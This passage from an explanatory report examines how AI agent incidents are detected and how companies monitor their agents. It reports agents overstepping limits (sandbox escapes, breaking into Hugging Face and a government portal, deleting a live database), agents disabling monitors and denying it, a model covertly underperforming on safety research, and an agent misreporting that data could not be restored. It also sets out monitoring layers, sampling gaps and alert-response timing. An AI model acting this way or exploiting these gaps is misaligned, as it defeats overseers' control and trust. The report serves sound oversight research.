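After a company learns what its agent did, the people affected still depend on being told. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about four weeks later, on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that date and the date of the breach, 18 June, which was 84 days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating first, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

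The notice was an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read it on 11 September. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses released emails and texts to report further delays in Canberra. A named security contact on each side would have saved days, but it wouldn't have shortened the eight weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach.

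The agency itself might also have detected the agent. Albanese said that the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Until the investigation reports, it is unclear whether the portal's logs were missing or nobody had read them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen websites when it filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police department's spam filter caught the message, so no investigator read it. Police found it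 in the website's records and the spam folder only after meeting Anthropic on 8 October, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*.

According to a police statement, Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after it was submitted and called the police nine days later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the department described this as a "two-month delay" and "unacceptable", though by the department's own dates the delay was 81 days.

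In response, US officials said on 9 October that they now require AI companies to notify parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. This requirement shortens only the delay between discovery and notification, which in most of these cases was much shorter than the delay before discovery.

### Incidents at ordinary companies

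The known incidents outside the laboratories mostly came to light because a customer or user complained.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor building an app with the software company Replit's coding agent, reported on social media that the agent had deleted his live database despite a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and promised stronger separation between test and live data. The agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. An agent's own explanation can delay recovery as well as detection.

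The passenger and a travel blog revealed the mistake by Delta's agent, and ABC News revealed the gym assistant's change to a waiting list. None of these accounts gives enough dates to fill a row of the table or suggests that the company's own monitoring flagged the action.

Companies' monitors may work more often than public reports suggest, because an incident that a monitor stops leaves customers and journalists with nothing to report. Few organisations in EMA's survey expected to hear of an out-of-scope action first from a customer or partner, though that may be optimistic.

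### Do the laboratory cases apply to commercial agents?

The strongest reason for doubt is that the agents in the Hugging Face case and the four breaches by Claude models had been told to break into a target. These incidents happened during tests run with safeguards removed so that the laboratories could measure what the models could do. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. They had also been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access, so they mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

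OpenAI's test was unusual in other ways. The main model was an internal prototype trained for persistence, and no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its commercial instructions and software, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating them. Even so, the frequency of such attacks in the laboratories is not a reliable forecast for a retailer's refund agent.

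The detection failures are more relevant to other companies than the attack itself. Missing classifiers help to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff who saw the warning signs let the test continue. The alert on 27 June came from an ordinary type of security tool and went to people who knew far more about agents than most companies' on-call staff do.

Two of the cases also involved everyday tasks. The agent in the Medicare portal was researching public spending on health. The false tip came from a released model filling in a web form. The tip was politely worded, so a classifier built to stop hacking would probably not have flagged it.

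The victims' side of the table is direct evidence about working organisations with their normal defences in place. Of the five organisations, only Hugging Face noticed. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach did not, and the police had the message but didn't know what it was. This is a poor result, though the sample is tiny and skewed. An organisation that detected and blocked one of these agents without finding out where it came from would have recorded an anonymous attack and probably wouldn't appear in the table.

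### Which incidents are missing?

Almost everything in the table comes from two companies that searched their records and published what they found. A company that did neither would not appear in it. In September, Google confirmed a case from May, but those two dates alone don't show how long the case went unnoticed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors maintain, draws mostly on press reports, so it tends to miss cases the press misses.

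Even the published accounts are selective. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the signs in May, the alert in June, the outage or the detection on 19 July. The evidence about detection therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its account is unflattering enough to be believable, but OpenAI chose what to include.

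Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which includes the false tip, doesn't name the organisations involved. Anthropic says that some of them asked not to be named and that identifying the organisations could expose weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are fair, but without the names, outsiders can't ask those organisations what they noticed and when. Members of Congress had already complained, in a letter from Rep. Casar's office, that Anthropic had withheld information they requested about the earlier breaches.

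More cases probably exist. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed. Anthropic reached a similar view about its own safeguards after discovering that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without its bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as seeing "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

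These gaps distort the detection times in both directions. Incidents that nobody has found yet have the longest delays and aren't in the table, so the true average could be longer than these rows suggest. Incidents that a monitor stops at once would lower the average, but companies have less reason to publish them. OpenAI did report one in September that it had caught within minutes.

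## How do AI companies monitor their own agents?

In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

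In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It has since expanded its monitoring considerably, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 29 October, describes the new system. The monitors look for misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what the company intended, such as deception, unauthorised actions or manipulating a test. The term is broader than "out-of-scope action", because an agent that lies in a progress report counts as misaligned even if it never exceeds its permissions.

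### Four layers of software, then a person

The system uses little computing power on most activity and more on cases that look suspicious. In the table, "frontier training" means training OpenAI's most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which its staff also use.

| Layer | What it reads | When it runs | What it passes on | What skips it |
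|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Before the other layers | Everything they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest | Frontier training and internal Codex use, which go straight to the reviewer |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | For frontier training and internal Codex use, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work | Activity that looks misaligned | Activity that the probes cleared, apart from the 5% |
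| 2. Investigative agent | The agent's whole history and the purpose of the test | When the reviewer flags something | Cases that need intervention, and cases worth studying | Whatever the reviewer cleared |
| 3. Automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs and other telemetry | Before an alert goes to a person | Cases that a person should see | Less sensitive work |

The probes are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it works, not the text it writes. OpenAI tuned them to miss as little as possible, which produces more false alarms. It is still assessing whether they can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

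The reviewer is a language model that receives the same context the agent had when it acted. To check the refund agent, it would receive the email, the policy and the order, and could detect that £400 doesn't match a £40 lamp. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between reviews of frontier training and internal Codex use.

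Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their earlier work with a summary to make room for more text. The summary may leave out a fault, so the investigative agent can go back through the full record. It can also run code in isolation to check evidence. OpenAI has two versions of this agent. The security investigator looks for cases that call for intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment), and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.

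The automated investigation then compares the transcript with what the network recorded. This should help when an agent's account of its actions is wrong, as it was when Replit's agent said that nobody could restore the deleted data.

Each layer checks only what the previous one passed on, so their misses add up. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, but suppose the probes catch 95% of harmful events, and the reviewer and the investigator each recognise 90% of those that reach them. Together they would catch about 77%. OpenAI reports that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, Terra and Luna. It acknowledges that part of that advantage came from a monitoring prompt it had optimised for Sol.

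### What a 5% sample can estimate

The random sample lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. Say they clear a million stretches of activity in a week. The reviewer then reads 50,000 of these, and ten turn out to be real problems. The sample is a twentieth of the total, so the probes probably missed about 200 problems, with a 95% range of roughly 100 to 370. If they correctly flagged another 800 that week, their recall was about 80%. (These numbers are invented too.)

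If the sample contained no problems, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the probes had missed no more than about 60 in the million. That would be reassuring for small lies in progress reports but much less so for break-ins, because a single missed break-in would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

The estimate also depends on how reliably the reviewer recognises problems. If it recognises only half of those it reads, the probes missed closer to 400 than 200. The sample doesn't cover frontier training or internal Codex use, because the probes don't screen either. Estimating what the reviewer misses there requires checking activity it cleared. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests, and these could provide that estimate if the auditors chose cases at random.

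### How much do the monitors cover?

OpenAI had published details of an earlier version of its monitoring in March. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking that read coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. Blockchain News reports that the monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes after they ended and covered more than 99.9% of traffic. It also caught every interaction that employees had independently reported, though that is a fairly easy test because employees can report only the problems they notice.

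The 99.9% coverage applied to coding agents. It gave no protection in the July incident, which began in internal cybersecurity tests where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a review for METR and Redwood Research, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined the system as it stood on 21 July, estimated its coverage and found weaknesses. METR has not verified the fixes that OpenAI reports. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent activity was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that matched or surpassed GPT-5.5. This doesn't strictly contradict the March figure, which covered different models and a narrower set of uses. But the width of the range suggests that even people with access to OpenAI's code found coverage hard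 to estimate precisely.

OpenAI now describes its monitoring coverage by type of work. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, it monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. "Most" is vague, but readers can at least use the list to look for gaps in coverage.

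### From alert to response

OpenAI's security and training teams usually receive the most serious alerts within 15 minutes. Because of false alarms, the company pages people around the clock only for frontier training. For other traffic it pages them only during working hours, and for internal Codex use it has switched paging off.

The July agents escaped during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday. An alert about a similar weekend escape might wait until Monday, because an evaluation isn't training, unless OpenAI makes an exception for dangerous tests. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. That could help more than faster paging because it wouldn't depend on anyone being awake.

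To see whether the new monitors would have made a difference in July, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with them running. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. (OpenAI's August report has agents on the internet about three days before the break-in, so the replay may have started from a later escape.)

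The replay is weaker evidence than the September detection because the people who expanded OpenAI's monitors in response to the July incident already knew what those agents had done. The retailer could likewise write a rule against refunds of ten times the price and test it on last month's £400 refund. The rule would catch that refund, but the test wouldn't show whether the retailer's monitors could catch a £40 refund to the wrong customer.

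A replay of a single incident also does not show how often the monitor raises false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every run would have passed. It does not show how people respond to an alert either. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and the right evidence, and they let the test continue. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay.

In September, OpenAI's monitors detected an escape that nobody knew was coming, and a person responded. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened containment. This is only one success, and OpenAI had strong reason to watch for this kind of incident after July. We can't calculate a detection rate from it because the number of escapes the monitors missed is unknown.

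### What the monitors found, and what they missed

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that in the first case, an agent suppressed the monitor's alerts after a researcher told it not to post messages on Slack. In the second, an agent removed a monitor from software it was adapting, and denied it when the user asked. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, although the agent itself was still monitored.

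Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. In the first case the monitor kept recording its findings, but no person was alerted. The breaches by Claude models were also discovered late because people did not read the records promptly.

OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. It has set Auto-Review, its check on risky tool calls, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work. It plans to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

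The monitors can also miss a problem when every individual action looks acceptable. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI on such a case. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra, when helping with safety research, added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

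OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence that the model was acting strategically and suggests that it finds the safety research tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Either way, a monitor that reads one session at a time would struggle to tell deliberately poor work from ordinary failure, whereas comparing results under the two descriptions made the pattern much clearer.

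OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that findings from its researchers' use may not apply elsewhere. It also describes auditor agents that search for situations in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would still detect and contain the behaviour. This should be a harder test than replaying events from July, because the auditor agents can produce failures that the monitors' designers haven't seen.

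### Anthropic's classifier for coding agents

OpenAI's layered monitors run alongside an agent during training without delaying its actions. Auto-Review can block an action before it happens. Anthropic has published error rates for a similar safeguard in Claude Code, its coding agent.

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people tire of this and stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the action instead. Its default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Only the repository the user is working in counts as trusted unless the user adds others.

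The classifier works in two stages, and gu-log (2026) lists Anthropic's results for each. An "overeager" action is one that goes further than the user asked.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

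The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more harmful actions. That tradeoff is probably sensible for a coding tool, because people would soon turn off a classifier that blocked one harmless call in twelve. For an agent that can issue refunds, the retailer might prefer the first stage's settings and have a clerk check the blocked actions.

The 17% is the least certain figure because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. There were many more attempts to leak data, but they were synthetic. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* adds that the 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's own internal use, so the rate of false alarms could be different at a company that does different work.

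A separate stress test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied in factors such as how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. The researchers extracted 253 actions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus judged the actions, and people verified its judgements. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (20%).

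Both sets of results can be accurate because Anthropic collected its 52 actions from real use, whereas the stress test used scenarios built to probe the classifier's limits. A company can't predict its own rate from either, particularly if its staff give agents vague instructions in shared systems.

The classifier's errors also have to be compared with those of the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts by hand, up from about 93% in earlier figures. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

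A controlled Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced a routine prompt with a dangerous command disguised to look ordinary. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode caught it 89% of the time. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught it only around 5% of the time. Paid testers may take less care than people working on their own systems, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

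Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour auto mode, because agents that don't stop for approval can do more work. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions, but the customers who switched may already have been more productive.

Outsiders have also begun to assess the risks from companies' internal agents. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and judged that they plausibly could. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research.

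### What could an ordinary organisation copy?

The retailer rents its model, so it can't copy everything that OpenAI does.

| Part of the system | Could the retailer copy it? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | No, unless it runs its own model | Access to the model's internal activity |
| Model-based reviewer | Mostly | The full text of each trace; the agent's reasoning only if the supplier provides it |
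| Investigative agent | Yes | Read-only access to traces and orders, and no access to the refund tool |
| Comparison with other telemetry | Yes | A trace ID stored with every payment |
| Classifier that approves or blocks actions | Yes | A point where the software can hold a tool call |
| Random sample of cleared activity | Yes | Enough runs to find rare errors |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Yes | A tested way to stop the agent |

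The retailer would lose little by going without probes. Probes are mainly used to avoid running an expensive reviewer on every run, and a retailer with 10,000 short runs a month could probably afford to review them all. A simple rule on the refund amount would also do some of the screening.

The agent's reasoning is harder to replace. Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning showed that the model had recognised a real company's system and carried on. Without that reasoning, a reviewer sees the same actions but has less evidence of whether the agent misunderstood its task or knowingly went beyond it. For the £400 refund, the order and the payment are enough to reveal the mistake, so the reasoning matters more for investigating it than for detecting it.

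A random sample would work less well at the retailer's scale. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 191 of the 8,000 runs it read and missed eight bad refunds among the rest. A 5% sample of the runs it cleared would be about 390 a month, and in two months out of three would include none of the eight. A clerk would need 65 hours to read the sample at ten minutes a run. The retailer could instead have a second model read it and combine the results over a year. This would find about five bad refunds if the model recognised every one in the sample.

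Some customers can use part of OpenAI's own system. A version of it monitors external use of tools by models above the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own software. But it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff, and it covers only one of the two programming interfaces that OpenAI mentions. It may also have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to keep a customer's data. It was built to detect misaligned models, so there is no particular reason to expect it to take the shop's refund policy into account.

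The automatic pause may be the easiest part to adapt. If nobody answers an alert within 30 minutes, the retailer's software could disable the agent's refund tool but still let it read emails and draft replies. A false alarm on a Saturday night would then delay some customers' refunds.

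## Does monitoring keep up as agents multiply?

The retailer gets 10,000 requests a month, so one clerk can read its alerts. A company whose agents complete a million runs a day handles about 3,000 times as many, and its monitoring could fall behind in four ways. Its staff may be unable to read all the alerts, the agents may do too much between checks, the computing may cost too much, and the monitors may become less accurate as the agents take on longer tasks and grow more capable. Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse. More frequent checks cost more, for example, and a monitor tuned to raise fewer alerts usually misses more harm.

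### The number of alerts

Suppose ten of the million daily runs are harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag nine harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours a day, which is full-time work for some 210 people.

The general formula uses the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are harmful:

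precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

In this example, only about one alert in 1,100 is a real case, a precision of 0.09%. Raising recall to 100% would add one true alert a day, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that searches computer logs for intruders. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He doubted that any detector could achieve the lower rate and still catch at least half of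 the intrusions. The monitor in the agent example would need a similar rate, about one harmless run wrongly flagged in 110,000, for half of its alerts to be real.

The result depends heavily on what the company counts as harm. This table shows the results of applying the same monitor to a million runs, using base rates from earlier cases.

| Kind of harm | Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
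|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, as in GPT-5's successful runs in the tests by Cao and colleagues | 27% | 243,000 | 7,300 | 97% |
| Bad refunds, as at the retailer | 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| The ten harmful runs above | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Serious incidents, as in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 120 million | One every four months or so | 10,000 | Under 1 in a million |

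A monitor that works well for everyday policy errors can therefore be almost useless for break-ins.

Growth alone doesn't change precision. If the company doubles its runs and the harmful share stays the same, true and false alerts both double, and so does the work of reviewing them. Precision falls when the agents become safer, because there are fewer real alerts but about as many false ones. Axelsson expected the ratio to get worse over time, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. Attacks on agents may also grow more slowly than the records, but an agent's own mistakes probably increase with the number of runs.

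Longer runs are more likely to trigger a false alert if the monitor judges each action separately. With a 1% false-positive rate per action, a harmless run of 20 actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alert, and a run of 100 actions has a 63% chance. These figures assume the errors are unrelated, so the true ones would probably be somewhat lower. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls, which by the same calculation would interrupt about 8% of 20-call runs.

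Anthropic has reported a much lower rate for a narrower job. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops people from extracting information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from Claude. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At a million exchanges a day, that would produce 500 alerts and 83 hours of review. A monitor for agents has to recognise many more kinds of harm, so its rate may be much higher.

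Some research on agent monitors allows far higher false-positive rates. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on detecting agents that secretly pursue their own goals, scores monitors at rates of up to 20%. It sets that limit because a higher rate would overwhelm the more resource-intensive checks that follow. In the million-run example, a 20% rate would produce 200,000 false alerts a day, so a monitor could score well on this measure and still be unusable.

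A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that its monitor wrongly flags fewer than one run in 100,000, the company would have to test it on about 300,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

### Adding a second monitor

Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates rereads only the runs that the first one flagged. About eight harmful runs and 100 harmless ones would still be flagged, which would cut review time from 1,670 hours a day to 18, but the company would miss about one more harmful run.

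This assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If both are similar models reading the same trace, they will often misclassify the same runs. For example, both might flag a customer's harmless message, "ignore my last email, the lamp cost £40", as a prompt injection.

If two monitors each wrongly flag a share *f* of harmless runs, and the correlation between their errors is *c*, then the share of harmless runs that both flag is *f*² + *c* × *f* × (1 − *f*).

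| Correlation between the monitors' errors | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8.1 | 100 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 2,080 | 350 |
| 0.77 | 8.8 | 7,720 | 1,290 |
| 1 (identical) | 9 | 10,000 | 1,670 |

The 0.77 is the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The third row is only an illustration, because a wrong forecast isn't the same as a false alarm about a refund. But even a correlation of 0.2 leaves about 20 times as many false alerts as independent errors would.

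Other tests also suggest that models tend to fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

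*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture had more strongly correlated errors, so a second monitor from a different model family should help. The October practices recommend one for cross-checking an incident. It may not be enough, though, since the three forecasting models all came from different developers.

A second monitor that uses different evidence is probably a better choice. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes seemed to pick up different signals than classifiers that read a model's text do, and that combining the two could work better than using either alone. The retailer can't use probes on a rented model, but it can compare each flagged refund with the price in its order database, a check that the wording of a customer's email can't affect.

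Some companies might prefer to raise an alert when either monitor flags a run, so that they miss fewer harmful runs. Two independent monitors would then miss one in every 100 harmful runs. With a correlation of 0.77, they would miss about eight, only slightly fewer than the ten a single monitor misses.

### The people who read the alerts

Even 18 hours of review a day is too much for one person. Someone who works eight hours clears 48 of the 108 alerts, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. After a week, a new alert would wait almost nine days before anyone read it.

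Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if only a low share were real. He thought that even 100 alarms, half of them false, would be intolerable, and in the two-monitor example about 93% are false. Axelsson was giving his judgement, not a measurement, though he noted supporting security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when staff have become used to false alarms.

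People can also start approving things without reading them properly. If people reviewing alerts did as badly as Anthropic's paid testers did with disguised commands, they would recognise about one of the eight real cases a day, and only one every two or three days once they were tired. They would probably do better, because an alert warns them that something may be wrong, whereas the testers were approving routine commands to get on with a task. Still, a calculation that assumes human reviewers make no mistakes overstates how much harm the whole system catches.

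### The time between checks

OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between reviews. At that interval, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions between reviews. If it goes wrong at a random moment, it takes another 180 actions on average before the next review begins. A hundred agents with the same fault would together take an average of 18,000.

An agent that takes 12 actions a minute could take 216 in the 18 minutes before a person began reviewing September's escape at OpenAI. Most of Zenity's respondents estimated that detection and response take five hours or more, long enough for the same agent to take at least 3,600 actions.

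More frequent checks reduce these numbers, but what a check can prevent depends on whether it comes before, during or after the action.

| When the check happens | What it can do | What it costs or misses | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Prevent the harm | Delays the agent; can't take later steps into account | Hold the £400 refund and compare it with the price paid |
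| During the run, without holding actions | Limit further harm | The first harmful actions may already be complete | Stop the agent after the refund but before the next customer |
| After the run | Use the full record and compare many runs | Can't prevent harm in that run | Notice that refunds rose after a change to the instructions |

The version of OpenAI's monitoring that covers customers' agents checks them while they run. OpenAI's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the review is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working during it. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

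Checking before every action would be safer but slower. If each check took two seconds, an agent that acts every five seconds would complete about 29% fewer actions. The retailer can avoid most of this delay by checking only the calls that move money. In the lamp case, a one-second check before each of the three tool calls would add three seconds to a 7.4-second run, while checking only the refund would add one second.

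### The cost of computing and storage

A monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running that model, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model, because they reuse numbers that the watched model has already computed, and they made about as few errors. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure gave better results than using Flash on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

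Anthropic has made similar savings. Its 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude, and it puts the overhead of its current system at roughly 1%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that collects such figures. Cunningham and colleagues explain how the overhead fell. They first built a classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, which was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the 2025 system. They then had a smaller model screen every exchange and pass about 10% to a stronger one. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the computing needed by a factor of 5.4.

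The smaller model cost a third as much per exchange as the stronger one but handled ten times as many exchanges, so it accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing the smaller model with a probe, and adding a probe to the stronger classifier, cut the cost by a further factor of eight.

Both companies measured prompts and replies on a few dangerous subjects, so the figures give little indication of how much computing power it takes to check whether an agent did its job properly. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI says monitoring all external use of tools by GPT-6 Astra takes a significant amount of computing power, but it doesn't give a figure.

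An ordinary company has to pay for a model to read its traces. *AutoRAS* (2026), a study of how to design more reliable agent systems, compared several models on 100 runs that people had labelled for nine types of failure.

| Model used as monitor | Agreement with people | Cost of 100 runs | Cost of a million similar runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | $0.17 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | $0.31 | $3,100 |
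| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.6% | $3.62 | $36,200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | $4.89 | $48,900 |

GPT-5.4 cost almost 29 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 but agreed with people on only two more of the 900 judgements. The runs were general-knowledge and mathematics questions. A company's longer runs would cost more to read, and a stronger model might then be worth its price. The agreement figures are also less impressive than they look, because if most types of failure were rare, a monitor that never reported a failure would still agree with people most of the time.

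Human review can easily cost more than the computing. At $30 an hour, the 1,670 hours of review in the first example cost about $50,000 a day. A more expensive monitor that raised fewer false alerts could therefore save money overall.

Storing traces adds to the cost, and the amount of text can grow much faster than the number of steps. Each model call normally includes the conversation so far, so a trace that keeps the full input of every call stores the early text many times. Suppose each of a run's 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, or about four kilobytes of text. The run contains 0.4 megabytes of distinct text, but its trace contains about 20 megabytes. A million such runs a day would produce about 20 terabytes of traces instead of 0.4. Storing each message once and linking to it would avoid most of the extra storage.

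Sampling saves storage and computing, but it is a poor way to catch rare harm. A 5% sample of the million runs contains an average of half a harmful run a day, and on 60% of days it contains none. The company would have to sample 26% of its runs for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten harmful runs, and it would still miss about seven on average.

Over a month, the 5% sample would include about 15 of 300 harmful runs. That is enough for a rough estimate of how often harm occurs, but the company would never review the other 285. Discussing its own monitoring, OpenAI similarly notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

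A company can do better by temporarily storing the trace of every run and deciding whether to keep it once the run ends. The retailer could then keep the traces of all refunds above £100 and a sample of the rest. This would preserve the trace of the £400 refund, but probably not that of the £40 refund that went to the wrong customer.

### Longer runs

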